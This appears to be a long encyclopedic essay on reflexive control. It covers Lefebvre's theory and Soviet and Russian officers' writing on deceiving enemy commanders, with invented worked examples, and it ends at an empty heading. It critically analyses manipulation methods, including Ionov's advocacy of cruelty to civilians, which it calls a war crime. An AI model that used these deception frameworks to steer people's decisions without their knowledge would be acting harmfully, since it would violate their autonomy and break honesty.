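# Reflexive Control in Soviet and Russian Military Thought

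## Lefebvre's theory and the Soviet practice of military deception

Reflexive control (in Russian, *refleksivnoe upravlenie*) is a theory of how to lead an opponent to make the decision one wants while he believes the choice is his own. The Soviet mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed it in the 1960s. Soviet officers took it up in articles on deceiving an enemy commander, and Russian officers later used it in their writing on information warfare. Since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Western commentators have often used it to explain Russian conduct. Analysts disagree about how far the armed forces ever adopted the theory beyond publishing articles about it.

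Lefebvre, a native of Leningrad, built models of strategic conflict in the mid-1960s. *В.А. Лефевру — 80* (2016), a tribute on his eightieth birthday, credits him with adding the ideas of the reflexive system and reflexive control to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The bibliography of *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory* (2010) dates his first paper on the logic of reflexive games to 1965. His book *Conflicting Structures* followed in 1967. He later moved to the United States and worked at the University of California, Irvine.

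The "control" in "reflexive control" comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Naganuma (長沼) names cybernetics among the theory's sources in *ロシアにとっての「認知領域の戦い」*, a Japanese study of Russia's "battle in the cognitive domain". According to the Dutch major Kamphuis, the "reflex" is the controlling side's ability to imitate the opponent's thoughts. The word can also suggest a knee-jerk response in the target, and Naganuma derives it from the psychology of reflexes, but Kamphuis's reading fits Lefebvre's mathematics much better.

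### The grounds for a decision

In the 1967 book, Lefebvre wrote that one side cannot force a pattern of behaviour on the other and must instead give it "grounds for making logical decisions" that the first side has settled in advance (translation quoted in Klarić and Mandić, *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, 2024). He defined reflexive control as the passing of those grounds from one side to the other. By 1974 another Soviet writer, K. V. Tarakonov, was using almost the same definition. The American analyst Timothy Thomas repeats it in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (2019), writing that the enemy receives reasons from which he can "logically infer his own decision".

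Reflexive control requires a target who reasons logically enough to reach the conclusion the other side has prepared for him, so it may fail against a careless or erratic opponent.

The target must also make the decision himself, which is part of the definition, and he must not notice the influence. Lefebvre states the second condition most plainly in a remark about Soviet propaganda aimed at the West, where success depends on "masking the very fact of influence". Chotikul (1986) quotes the remark in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, an exploratory study written at the US Naval Postgraduate School for a military test unit, the C3CM Joint Test Force. The two conditions explain the seemingly contradictory phrase "latently forcing him to act voluntarily" in the NATO Defense College's *Russia's Renewed Military*, since the target chooses freely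 among options that someone else has arranged.

Lefebvre later distinguished two kinds of reflexive control, constructive and destructive. Constructive control leads the target, either an enemy or one's own citizens, to a decision that serves the controlling side. Destructive control wrecks or paralyses an enemy's decision-making process. This second kind fits the original definition poorly, because a paralysed staff draws no inferences, and it let later writers count measures that merely confuse an enemy as reflexive control.

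Some of the strongest claims about the Soviet state's early interest in the theory come from Lefebvre himself. Klarić and Mandić report his statement that the KGB, the Soviet security service, closely supervised its development. Chotikul cites him for the claim that the authorities had made it top secret in the few years before 1986. Both claims may be true, but Lefebvre was living in the United States by then, he had an interest in his theory being seen as important, and a Moscow publisher had printed the definition in 1967.

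### Two crossings and one reserve

In a hypothetical example, an attacker, X, must cross a river at one of two places. The northern crossing has a road and firm banks, while the southern has neither. The defender, Y, has one reserve, which can hold either crossing but not both. In Lefebvre's notation, as *Multi-layer Analysis of IoT-based Systems* (2017) summarises it, T is the situation itself, here the river and the troops beside it. Tx is X's image of the situation. Txy is Y's image of X's image, or what the defender believes the attacker sees.

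Reflexion is representing to oneself how another person sees the situation and reasons about it, and its rank is the number of such layers a side takes into account. An attacker at rank 0 consults only Tx, so he goes north because it looks easier. A defender at rank 1 forms Txy, sees that the north will tempt the attacker, and puts the reserve there. The rank-0 attacker runs into it. An attacker at rank 2 expects the defender to reason this way, so he crosses in the south, where the ground is bad but nobody is on the far bank.

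If the defender reasons one layer deeper, he works out that the attacker expects to find him in the north, so he sends the reserve south. This succeeds against the rank-2 attacker but fails badly against the rank-0 attacker, who never formed that expectation and is already driving up the northern road.

Thomas wrote in an earlier survey, *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004), that the side with the highest rank has the best chance of winning. The river example suggests, more narrowly, that being one layer ahead of the opponent helps, but being two or three layers ahead may be worse than not being ahead at all. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (2018) includes a related limit. An agent of rank k treats everyone at his own rank or above as if they stood at rank k − 1, so he never assumes that anyone reasons as deeply as he does.

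So far both sides only predict. Control begins when the attacker acts to shape what the defender thinks. Suppose he means to cross in the south. He sends engineers to measure the northern bank in daylight and parks bridging equipment where aircraft will photograph it. The river is the same, but Txy has changed, and the defender now believes that the attacker has settled on the north. If he takes the survey at face value, he soundly concludes that the reserve belongs there. A defender who reasons one layer deeper asks why the engineers came by day, decides that the attacker wanted him to see them, and holds the south.

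The attacker therefore needs to know how far this particular opponent reasons. He can record the answer in the notation, but he has to get it from intelligence about the opponent.

### Maskirovka

Russian armies were deceiving their enemies long before Lefebvre. They call this *maskirovka*, which English writers often translate simply as "camouflage". Kamphuis writes that it includes concealment, imitation, misinformation, secrecy, feints and diversions. The Czech cyber specialist Daniel Bagge, whom Naganuma cites, defines it as a set of measures that protect combat operations and the daily activity of troops by misleading the enemy about the presence and position of forces, their condition and readiness, and the commander's plans.

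A deception of this kind has to look natural. Kamphuis writes that it must fit the enemy's strategic assumptions and his picture of how Russians fight. It also has to vary, because the enemy learns. Thomas, drawing on a conversation with a Russian officer in Moscow in 1998, lists avoiding stereotypes (*shablon*) among the ways to achieve surprise. Kamphuis noticed that these two demands conflict, because the deceiver reinforces the enemy's stereotype of him and then acts against it. Bagge's definition covers daily routine as well as battle, so deception must continue between operations. If a division hid its vehicles only in the week before an attack, the change would alert the enemy.

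Maskirovka applies at every level of command, from a company hiding under camouflage nets to a general staff concealing the direction of a campaign. The Russian army had a school for it as early as 1904. According to Thomas, who relies on a 1994 article in the military newspaper *Krasnaya zvezda*, this Higher School of Maskirovka laid the basis for later concepts and wrote manuals that outlasted it. The army closed the school in 1929, more than thirty years before Lefebvre's first paper on reflexive games, so a clever Soviet ruse does not prove that its planners had read him.

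Reflexive control adds a way to plan deception around one decision that the enemy is to make. The planner works backwards from that decision to the beliefs that would lead the enemy to it, and then to the signs that would produce those beliefs. Hiding a force denies the enemy information but does not direct what he does next. In the river example, the netting over the southern assembly area and the daylight survey in the north are both maskirovka, but only the survey is meant to bring the reserve to a particular place.

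Kamphuis treats reflexive control as a refinement of maskirovka. Lefebvre made a broader claim in 1967, writing that all provocation, lying and deception results from reflexive control. By that definition, any army that deceives its enemy practises reflexive control, so the term doesn't distinguish Soviet practice from any other. It is more useful to test the evidence against the narrower sense, in which one side chooses the decision it wants its opponent to make and models how the opponent would reach it.

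### Reid's ten mechanisms

In a chapter of the 1987 volume *Soviet Strategic Deception*, the American analyst Clifford Reid made the fullest Western attempt to classify the methods of reflexive control. Working only from Soviet sources, he identified ten mechanisms. This report takes the list from Thomas's 2004 summary, which gives each mechanism about a line, and the military examples that follow are invented. Most of the mechanisms differ in what the controlling side passes to the target.

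The simplest method of reflexive control is to give an opponent a false or incomplete picture of the situation, for example by placing dummy tanks in a wood or keeping a real division's radios silent.

Other mechanisms work on goals. One side can create a goal for its opponent by posing a threat to which he must rationally respond. For example, an army that moves towards the enemy's only fuel depot makes defending the depot his goal. A side can also form its opponent's goal indirectly through the picture it gives him of the situation, such as by making a sector look thinly held so that he attempts a breakthrough where guns are waiting. Or it can give him a false image of its own goal, as in an ordinary feint. Thomas gives the example of a basketball player who makes his opponent misjudge where he is going.

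Two mechanisms convey an image of how the controlling side itself sees the situation, and they work only on a target who considers what his enemy thinks. Suppose the enemy captures a doctored intelligence summary suggesting that our staff has not noticed his armoured brigade. He now has a false image of our perception and will probably leave the brigade where it is. If he instead decides to attack with it because he thinks it unseen, he has deduced a new goal from our supposed blindness. Reid counts this as a separate mechanism, and according to Thomas's summary it carries additional risk. The risk rises with each further inference the target must draw, because he may fail to draw it.

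The controlling side can also pass on a decision algorithm, the procedure by which a commander or staff gets from a goal and a picture of the situation to a decision. Lefebvre called this procedure "doctrine", a use of the word unrelated to a state's official military doctrine. For example, an army might end every exercise at dusk so that observers conclude it does not fight at night, and then attack at night. In Thomas's list, the algorithm is the controlling side's own. A shorter version of Reid's scheme, which Klarić and Mandić take from the Finnish officer Antti Vasara, instead refers to creating goals or a doctrine for the adversary, and adds the transfer of the desired decision itself.

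Thomas rightly remarks in a note that these first seven mechanisms are essentially those of deception. A Soviet or Russian operation that matches one of them therefore shows that somebody planned a deception, but not that the planner used Lefebvre's theory.

The last three are more distinctive. In one, a third party controls an engagement between two others, as when a state feeds each of two hostile neighbours reports of the other's mobilisation until both move troops away from its border. In another, the target is himself attempting reflexive control. The defender on the river who sees through the daylight survey can pretend to be fooled. He can send a column of empty lorries north with their headlights on and keep the reserve hidden in the south, so that the attacker believes the trick has worked and bases his next decision on that belief.

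The tenth mechanism is for an opponent who relies on game theory. Say that an unopposed crossing is worth 3 to the attacker in the north and 1 in the south, that a crossing against the reserve is worth nothing, and that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. A defender who follows the textbook places the reserve at random. He chooses the north with a probability p that leaves the attacker equally well off either way:

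3(1 − p) = p, so p = 3/4.

The attacker can then expect a gain of 3/4 wherever he crosses. But suppose he first convinces the defender that the southern bank is a bog and that a crossing there is worth only 1/3. The defender now solves

3(1 − p) = p/3, so p = 9/10.

The attacker crosses in the south, where the true value is still 1, and his expected gain rises to 9/10. The defender calculated correctly throughout, and the attacker benefited because he could predict those calculations.

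This case comes closest to de Goeij's (2023) reading in *Reflexive Control*, which describes the method as changing how the other side perceives its utilities, or what the possible outcomes are worth to it. Chotikul, drawing on the game theorist Martin Shubik, points to a related weakness. Players tend to assume that an opponent resembles them in everything the model leaves out, such as culture, personality and skill, which leaves them open to surprise.

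### Perception management

American readers usually meet the theory through a comparison with perception management, the American term for giving or withholding information to shape how foreign leaders and publics see things and so how they act. Thomas calls the two close in meaning but says reflexive control is more about controlling a subject than managing him. That distinction is weak by itself, and Thomas also observes that British and American theorists see the purpose of deception in much the same way as Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian officer who wrote on reflexive control in 1995. The mathematics is a firmer distinction, since E. T. Nozawa, an analyst at Lockheed Martin who corresponded with Thomas in 2001, found nothing in any Western school of thought equivalent to the equations of Lefebvre and his colleague Vladimir Lepsky.

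Kamphuis reports the view of Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, that the phrase "reflexive control" is no longer current in Russian sources and has partly been replaced by "perception management", a term apparently borrowed from Western writing. Kamphuis sides instead with Thomas, because the Soviet concept is older than Western thinking on information operations. Age does not settle the matter, since an older idea and a newer one can have the same content. Giles and Thomas also do not flatly contradict each other, because Giles is describing which words Russian authors now use, while Thomas is describing what the concept means. An officer could well write "perception management" and still plan backwards from the specific decision he wants his enemy to make.

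## What officers wrote about deceiving an enemy commander

In 1976 Colonel-General V. V. Druzhinin of the Soviet General Staff and D. S. Kontorov published *Problems of Military Systems Engineering*. They wrote that to control an enemy, one must influence his decisions, which requires "a profound knowledge of his politics, ideology, military doctrine, objectives" and forces, as well as his leaders' personal qualities, relations with one another and emotional state. Chotikul, who quotes the passage, also gives their four main types of reflexive control: camouflage, disinformation, demonstration and stimulation. The first two are ordinary maskirovka. Demonstration shows the enemy that one is ready to act. Stimulation, the only type that clearly matches Lefebvre's definition, gives him information that will make him act in a predetermined way.

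The advice to know one's enemy would suit any army, and Garvin, an American armour officer, quotes the same sentence in an article recommending reflexive control to US commanders. Druzhinin's rank is better evidence of Soviet interest than the sentence's content. According to Chotikul, Druzhinin and Kontorov also claimed that teachers, politicians, diplomats and administrators already used reflexive control widely, and that it gave excellent results in training and leading one's own troops. In these claims, the term seems to cover persuasion in general.

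K. V. Tarakanov had kept closer to Lefebvre in *Mathematics and Armed Conflict* (1974). His definition of reflexive control, which Thomas took from Clifford Reid's 1987 chapter, nearly matches Lefebvre's of 1967. Two writers are unlikely to arrive at such similar wording independently, though they could both recommend studying the enemy's character. Lefebvre's idea had therefore probably reached Soviet writing on the mathematics of war by 1974.

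Major General Mikhail Ionov, who taught at the Zhukov air defence academy, wrote about the same problem without using Lefebvre's term. Naganuma did not find "reflexive control" in Ionov's early 1970s article on influencing an opponent's decisions, and concludes that the Soviet military had not accepted the theory by then. Thomas argues that Ionov wrote about "control of the enemy" because no Soviet military encyclopedia listed "reflexive control", so the term could not officially exist. Ionov may well have known Lefebvre's work even though the idea had no official standing.

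Thomas adds that at first nobody was inclined to listen to Ionov. This claim probably comes from Ionov himself, since the only source Thomas cites in that passage is a 1994 article by Ionov.

### When military interest began

Lefebvre dated the start of reflexive control to 1963. In his account, as Chotikul reports it, he was then working at the Ministry of Defence's First Computer Center, in a unit under a Colonel Tkachenko that developed algorithms for automated decision-making. His colleagues relied on game theory and the principle of guaranteed results, by which a commander picks the option whose worst outcome, across everything the enemy might decide, is least bad. Lefebvre proposed a system in which one part would simulate one's own decisions, another would simulate the adversary's, and a third would choose. His critics objected that a sound decision must not depend on what the adversary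 decides. He answered that one could influence the adversary's decision by influencing his information, and he called this reflexive control.

If this account is right, the ministry employed the theory's author before the theory had a name. But it employed him to work on computing, and he said his idea went against the method his colleagues preferred.

His claim that the theory became top secret is harder to use because Chotikul gives two dates for it. Her introduction implies the early 1980s, but she later reports that Lefebvre dated the classification to shortly after 1968, when a KGB man named Panov wrote a secret report on his work. Neither date fits easily with the books that Tarakanov, Druzhinin and Kontorov published in the 1970s, or with Chotikul's own remark that Soviet officers knew the subject well and often came across it in their handbooks. Perhaps the authorities classified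 particular applications and left the general idea unclassified. Even then, the secrecy would show that security officials valued the research, but not that commanders used it.

Chotikul also interviewed Lefebvre in September 1984. He told her that American society was at rank 0 of reflexion, taking no account of how an opponent sees things, while Soviet society was at rank 1 and rising quickly through deliberate education. But a rank describes how one side reasons in one decision, and Chotikul gives no way to measure a whole society's rank. Lefebvre's evidence was anecdotal. For instance, he told students at the Naval Postgraduate School that Soviet children played reflexive guessing games as commonly as American children skipped rope. He was also anxious for Americans to take the subject seriously, and warning them that they were a rank behind served that purpose well.

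Yüksel (2023) gives a much later date in *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought*, a Leiden dissertation. Yüksel dates the start of academic research on reflexive control to the 1970s, as a response to American game theory, and finds that Russian military thinkers considered it worthy of attention only in the early 1990s. The 1970s is too late for the start of research, because Lefebvre's book came out in 1967. The early 1990s is also too late if the finding covers every officer, because Druzhinin wrote about the subject as a colonel-general in 1976.

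Yüksel's evidence, though, is mainly 43 articles from *Military Thought*, the armed forces' leading theoretical journal, used in a chapter on 1990 to 2010. The finding is plausible as a statement about open debate among officers. Ionov put "reflexive control" in the title of a *Military Thought* article in 1995, some twenty years after he began writing on the subject. Thomas, by contrast, dates a "practical-orientation" period from the late 1970s to the early 1990s but doesn't describe the practice. Most likely, a few officers and ministry researchers took up the idea in the 1960s and 1970s without official recognition, and a wider circle began to discuss it by name around the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

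### Ionov's scheme of 1995

In the 1995 article, Ionov described reflexive control as a series of measures, coordinated in time, place and aim, that make enemy commanders abandon their original plan and make decisions that put them at a disadvantage. He thought this was easier for a side that already knew the original plan. He called it a high art that requires knowledge of psychology, military history, the background of the particular conflict and both sides' weapons.

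Thomas sorts Ionov's methods under four headings: power pressure, false information about the situation, influence on the decision algorithm, and changes to the time available for a decision. Naganuma, who worked from Ionov's own articles, counts five because Ionov listed shaping the enemy's goals separately. Thomas includes it under false information.

Power pressure includes massing superior force, issuing ultimatums, raising the alert status of troops and making limited strikes. Armies did all of this long before Lefebvre, and most of it isn't maskirovka, since a threat works only if the enemy notices it. It also fits poorly with Lefebvre's statement that force cannot achieve control over an opponent's decision. An ultimatum can still qualify as reflexive control because it gives the enemy a reason and leaves the choice to him, whereas a strike that destroys a brigade just removes some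 of his options. One form of power pressure that Ionov suggests, threatening the enemy with risk, is much closer to the theory. The controlling side draws attention to its own irrational conduct or hands powers to an irresponsible person, so the enemy must allow for someone who may not back down when a sensible person would. This changes the enemy's picture of how the controlling side makes decisions, so it works only if he has such a picture.

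Almost all the measures for giving false information are old techniques of maskirovka (military deception). Ionov recommends showing weakness where one is strong, building mock installations where one is weak, and deliberately losing important documents, and he also includes the Trojan Horse.

The measures for shaping goals include leaving an encircled enemy a way out. Commanders have long done this too, but it fits Lefebvre's definition better than a dummy tank does, because the road really is open. The surrounded commander reasons correctly that he can save his men by taking it, and he gives up the position that the other side wanted. Ionov also proposed provoking the enemy into retaliation that would cost him troops, equipment and time.

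More of what Ionov says about the decision algorithm is new. He proposes that an army repeat certain actions until the enemy regards them as routine, and that a state publish a deliberately distorted military doctrine. Unlike a dummy tank, a false doctrine could mislead the enemy about situations that have not yet arisen. If a state declared that its army would always defend the border towns, an enemy staff might plan on that basis for years and then find the army behind a river instead. However, the state's own officers also read its doctrine, so someone must tell them which parts to ignore without the enemy finding out. Ionov also lists strikes on command systems and key figures under this heading, but these belong with what Lefebvre called destructive control because they do not lead the enemy to a particular conclusion.

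Ionov suggested two ways to change the time in which an enemy commander decides. One is ordinary surprise, or opening combat unexpectedly. The other is to pass him information about the background of a similar earlier conflict, so that he thinks he knows what is coming and decides hastily. For example, a staff that has just studied a border clash in which the attackers withdrew after two days may find the new case familiar, cut short its deliberation, and keep its reserves in barracks because it expects another short raid.

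Most of the individual measures in Ionov's scheme are traditional, but their arrangement owes more to Lefebvre. Apart from power pressure, Ionov grouped the measures by the part of the enemy commander's decision they act on: his picture of the situation, his goal, his decision algorithm and his timing. According to Chotikul, Lefebvre had already given separate symbols to the map, the goal and the doctrine in 1964. She does not name timing among these elements, but an officer who had to act before the enemy did would have good reason to add it.

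Ionov also wanted planners to study the enemy commander's personality and position. A commander might fear danger or be uncompromising, but his place in the chain of command would also shape what he did.

### Detection, coalitions and cruelty

In July 1995 Ionov published another article, "Control of the Enemy", in the naval journal *Morskoi sbornik*. He told commanders to picture the enemy's probable response before imposing any conditions on him. He warned that the response would be uncertain, because the enemy might discover the attempt and begin controlling the commander's side in return. Improvements in weapons, and above all in reconnaissance, made discovery more likely. A commander therefore needs current information on the enemy's forces and actions, both to exert control and to slow the enemy's counter-control. The risk of discovery seriously limits the theory, because a side that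 doesn't know its plan has failed will go on acting as if the enemy believed it, and the enemy can exploit that.

Coalitions are even harder to control. In his *Military Thought* article, Ionov wrote that an enemy coalition is a far more complex system than a single state because its stability shifts with conditions inside each member and relations among them. The members also differ sharply in aims, politics, ethics and ways of thinking. A threat that persuades one government to stay out of a war might persuade its neighbour to join, so the controlling side would need a separate model of each. Among his methods of power pressure, Ionov recommends showing mercy to an enemy's ally that has stopped fighting, which gives the remaining allies a reason to stop too.

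The same list includes the demonstration of ruthless actions. Ionov's naval article is more explicit, making harsh pressure one of its principles for controlling an enemy. According to Thomas, his examples were deliberate cruelty to civilians or prisoners of war in the combat zone, and a declaration of unrestricted submarine warfare, under which submarines would sink even neutral ships. Such cruelty is a war crime. It also differs greatly from Lefebvre's idea of a target who never notices the influence, since terror depends on the victims and their government knowing who is responsible.

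### Leonenko's filter

Colonel S. Leonenko's article "Reflexive Control of the Enemy" appeared in the army journal *Armeiskii sbornik* in the same year. He defined reflexive control as transmitting "motives and grounds" that stimulate the enemy to make the decision the controlling side wants, one unfavourable to the enemy. The word "motives" makes this broader than Lefebvre's formula, because a frightened or compromised man has a motive to act in a certain way without inferring anything from false evidence. Thomas's summary of Leonenko's methods includes blackmail by force and the compromising of officers, as well as camouflage and disinformation.

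Leonenko uses the word "filter" for the stable set of concepts, knowledge and experience by which a commander separates true and necessary information from the rest. The filter affects what the commander believes, and he then uses his decision algorithm to turn those beliefs into an order. Leonenko says the main task of reflexive control is to find the weak link in the filter and exploit it. For example, if a commander trusts aerial photographs and discounts what prisoners tell him, a deceiver who knows this can put dummy tanks where aircraft will photograph them, and need not worry much about prisoners who tell the truth. The same dummies might not fool a commander who trusts prisoners more than photographs.

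To find such a weakness, planners need to know the enemy's favourite methods of fighting and have a psychological portrait of the commander, including his biography and habits. Garvin quotes Leonenko's point about the weak link as a remark by Thomas, who was summarising Leonenko.

Leonenko also argued that maskirovka had replaced stratagems as the main tool of reflexive control. A stratagem here is a single ruse, while maskirovka is a set of measures that an army can keep up every day. Thomas notes that many people dispute the claim, and he cites Chinese work on electronic stratagems against it. If Leonenko was right, reflexive control is even harder to recognise from outside, because the Russian army would be using its main tool anyway.

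Leonenko thought computers could make deception harder in some ways and easier in others. They process data and calculate options quickly, so they can expose a deception. If the enemy shows two hundred tanks in the north but delivers fuel there for only forty, a computer that compares the figures will find the discrepancy. But computers lack human intuition. An officer who sees engineers measuring a river bank in full daylight may wonder why they are being so careless, while a program that counts bridging equipment just adds theirs to the northern total. Leonenko was judging the computers of 1995, and in a 2004 note Thomas asked what powers computers might assume in the future.

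By the same reasoning, Leonenko wrote that one must now act on technical reconnaissance equipment and "especially weapons guidance systems" as well as on people, because such systems are impassive and do not perceive what a person reacts to. Misleading a missile, for example, requires supplying the heat or radar reflection that it homes in on. Thomas distinguishes the sensors that collect data from the people who interpret it and decide. He gives the example of Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, who fooled NATO's sensors so that NATO fired at fake targets.

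Decoying a missile is not reflexive control in Lefebvre's sense, because the missile has no image of what its enemy thinks. The deception may become reflexive control if the false reading reaches a commander and leads him to the decision the deceiver planned for.

Later officers closely repeated this earlier writing. In 2002 Stanislav Ermak and Aleksandr Raskin defined reflexive control as measures linked by "goal, place, and time" that force the enemy to reject his initial plan, which is Ionov's 1995 description with small changes. In 2006 I. N. Vorobyov and V. A. Kiselev used much the same words to describe deception in the Second World War, which ended almost twenty years before Lefebvre proposed his theory. Thomas, who collected these definitions in his 2019 study, goes too far when he concludes from them that Russian planners consider reflexive control when they develop an operation.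 The definitions show that officers proposed the idea and that others repeated it for more than a decade, but a staff that had never read the journals could have built the same mock installations. Better evidence would be a staff's own orders or exercise records, ideally stating what decision it wanted the enemy commander to make and why it expected him to make it.

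## Information warfare, official documents and Russian sceptics

In November 1995, a few months after Ionov's and Leonenko's articles, Vitaly Tsygichko and Dmitry Chereshkin, scientists at the Systems Analysis Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, discussed reflexive control in an article on information warfare. It appeared in the newspaper *Nezavisimoe voennoe obozrenie* (*Independent Military Review*), and they suggested in the title that information warfare might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In Thomas's summary, they argued that false or distorted information affects an enemy's decisions and therefore how he fights. They also argued that the techniques for sending it control him reflexively and give military art new tools.

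Ionov could have written much the same about a deliberately lost document, but Tsygichko and Chereshkin treated the information itself as a weapon. A ruse is usually part of one operation, while a state can use an information weapon in peacetime, and against a government or a population as well as a commander. Russian writers on information warfare count both technical systems and people's minds as targets, so reflexive control, a theory of how people reach decisions, fitted easily into their work.

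Major General N. I. Turko, who taught at the General Staff Academy, discussed reflexive control at a Moscow conference in February 1996. According to Thomas, Turko judged it more important than traditional firepower for achieving military objectives. But in the sentence Thomas quotes from their conference report, Turko and A. A. Prokhozhev warn that an opponent's use of reflexive control against Russia, through information warfare, may be more dangerous than his direct use of armed force. The sentence is not a recommendation that the Russian army rely on reflexive control instead of artillery.

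Turko feared it because he believed that American information weapons had done more than any others to bring down the Soviet Union. He and Prokhozhev defined a state's "information resources" to include databases, networks, and the scientists and administrators who work with them. By that definition, misleading an official and disabling his computer are both attacks on the state's information resources.

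V. Kovalev, a member of the Academy of Military Science, had a similar worry in 2005. He wrote that joint Russian-American modelling of nuclear deterrence offered "excellent opportunities for reflexive control over the Russian side". Thomas, who calls reflexive control a strictly Russian concept, finds it interesting that Kovalev credited Americans with it. But Kovalev only had to believe that the American modellers could supply assumptions that would lead their Russian colleagues to a conclusion that suited the Americans. He was using the term for manipulation by anybody, so his article is poor evidence of a specifically Russian method.

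Security officials did take an interest in the theory. The journal *Reflexive Processes and Control* first appeared in February 2001, with Lefebvre's colleague Lepsky as editor. Its editorial council included a member of FAPSI, the government communications agency, and the deputy head of the Security Council's information security committee. Two Americans and a Canadian also sat on the council, so these officials were not keeping the theory secret. Thomas reports that Lepsky hoped joint work on it would move Russia and the United States from confrontation to partnership.

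### Komov's "intellectual" methods

Colonel S. A. Komov wrote more about information warfare in the 1990s than perhaps any other Russian officer. In a 1997 article in *Military Thought*, he renamed reflexive control the "intellectual" methods of information warfare and listed them. Thomas reproduces the list with twelve entries, but "overload" appears twice with slightly different descriptions, so Komov may have intended only eleven.

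Most of the methods lead the enemy to act. Distraction presents a real or imaginary threat to his flank or rear while he is preparing, so he reconsiders where to attack. Deception, a term Komov uses narrowly, makes him move forces to the threatened region. Provocation leads him to take action that helps the other side. Exhaustion leads him to carry out useless operations, so he enters the battle with fewer resources. Division convinces him that he must act against his own coalition's interests.

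Pacification and deterrence are meant to keep the enemy from acting. An army pacifies its enemy by passing off preparations for an offensive as scheduled training, and deters him by making its own superiority look insurmountable. Both methods fit Lefebvre's definition of reflexive control, as do methods that draw the enemy into action.

Overload fits less well. A staff that receives hundreds of contradictory messages may decide nothing or decide at random, and the sender chose neither outcome in advance. Paralysis, in which the enemy perceives a specific threat to a vital interest or weak spot, may or may not fit. It fits if he freezes because he has concluded that any move would expose the weak spot, which is the inference the other side wanted. If he is too alarmed to think, this is what Lefebvre called destructive control.

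Suggestion and pressure have little to do with a commander's reasoning. Komov describes suggestion as information that affects the enemy legally, morally or ideologically, and pressure as information that discredits a government in the eyes of its people. Neither requires a model of a particular decision-maker, and both look like ordinary propaganda. Komov's new name for the idea also makes it harder to trace. Searching Russian journals only for "reflexive control" would miss some of the writing on it, but counting everything on Komov's list would include much that Lefebvre's definition excludes.

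### Chausov's measure of risk

Captain First Rank F. Chausov kept the old name. In the naval journal *Morskoi sbornik* in 1999, he defined reflexive control as intentionally conveying to the opposing side a set of information that will cause it to make a decision appropriate to that information. He gave five principles:

- Planners need a clear goal and a complete picture of the measures required to reach it.
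- They need a sufficiently complete picture of the intellectual potential of commanders and staff officers.
- The goals, missions, place, time and methods must agree with one another.
- Planners must model or forecast the condition a side will be in when the measures take effect.
- They must anticipate events.

Chausov's principle about intellectual potential, as Thomas summarises it, could refer to enemy officers or Russian ones. Yüksel takes it to mean Russian commanders. If it refers to enemy officers, it resembles Leonenko's advice to study how the opposing commander thinks.

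Chausov also proposed a way to quantify the risk of relying on an enemy's mistake. He defined it as the difference between a plan's situational effectiveness, which is what it should achieve if events go as the commander has projected, and its guaranteed effectiveness, which is the least it will achieve whatever the enemy does.

Suppose the attacker in the river-crossing example of Lefebvre's theory judges success by the share of his brigade across by nightfall (the figures here are invented). He stages a survey in the north and crosses in the south. If the defender sends his reserve north, 90 per cent of the brigade gets across. If the defender sees through the survey and holds the south, only 20 per cent does. The guaranteed result is 20 per cent, the projected result is 90 per cent, and the risk is the difference, 70 points. If the attacker instead divided the brigade between the two crossings,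 50 per cent would get across wherever the reserve went, so the risk would be zero.

Under the principle of guaranteed results, which Lefebvre's colleagues preferred in the 1960s, the commander compares 20 with 50 and divides his brigade. Chausov's measure adds that the ruse stakes 70 points on the enemy's cooperation. It doesn't tell him how likely that cooperation is. If p is the probability that the defender falls for the survey, the ruse has the better average result when

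90p + 20(1 − p) > 50, so p > 3/7.

The ruse must therefore work about 43 per cent of the time. The formula that Thomas reproduces has no term for p, the probability that the ruse works. A commander would have to estimate p from what he knew about the defender, and an error in that estimate could easily matter more than an error in any of the other figures.

### Networks and information packets

By 2005 Russian officers were also applying the idea to network-centric warfare, the American concept of linking sensors, headquarters and weapons so that they share one picture of the battlefield. A. V. Raskin and V. S. Pelyak proposed a layered scheme for creating "controlled chaos" in such a force. The first layer is reflexive control. In their account of it, quoted by Yüksel, the attacker identifies the main decision-makers in the enemy leadership for various situations and sends them information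 on which to base their decisions. In the remaining layers, the attacker uses "destructive control" against the network to gain information superiority.

Like Lefebvre, Raskin and Pelyak wanted to know who makes the decision. A network can put the same photograph on a hundred screens, but someone still has to order the reserve to move. Raskin and Pelyak's layers could work against each other, though. A commander can't act on a false report that jamming has kept from him, so the attacker would have to leave some channels open or delay the jamming until the commander had decided.

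V. N. Karankevich made a similar point about individuals in *Military Thought* in 2006. He thought officers should worry less about deceiving enemy reconnaissance and more about controlling the person who decides what enemy troops will do, if necessary with partly true information. He expected computer networks to make this easier because an intruder could replace true data with false data.

In 2015, V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kiryushin went further and proposed a dedicated force for reflexive control in the journal of the Academy of Military Science. It would have its own table of posts and equipment and include specialists in psychological influence. As Thomas describes the plan, the force would study the opponent, advise the commander and send the enemy "information packets" before and during a battle. An information packet conceals a real situation or depicts one that doesn't exist. To design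 one, the specialists must know how the enemy's intelligence service pictures the Russian force and how the enemy commander uses that picture to make decisions. For instance, if the enemy commander usually reinforces the sector with the most radio traffic, a packet could be a few operators sending messages from an empty wood.

This proposal for a reflexive control unit in the armed forces came in 2015, 48 years after Lefebvre published his definition. It is unusually good evidence about practice, because its two authors probably would not have asked for such a unit if they had known of one that already did the job.

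Kazakov seems to have worked on the mathematics too. *Game-theoretical modeling of confrontation between the parties based on the reflexive control* (Vasiliev, Kazakov and Tarakanov, 2018) identifies the situation in which one side should begin reflexive control and proposes an algorithm for finding that side's best strategy. (A. F. Tarakanov, the co-author, is not the K. V. Tarakanov who defined reflexive control in 1974.) All three worked at the air force academy in Voronezh, so the theory still had followers in a military academy, though they published the paper in a journal of control science under the heading of socio-economic systems.

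Chausov himself meanwhile came to use the term "reflexive control" more loosely. His 1999 definition required the enemy to receive information and make a decision based on it. In 2017 he listed virus attacks and the electronic suppression of enemy networks as techniques of reflexive control, alongside false information. Electronic suppression fits the earlier definition poorly, because an enemy whose radio is jammed learns only that someone is jamming it.

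### What counts as doctrine

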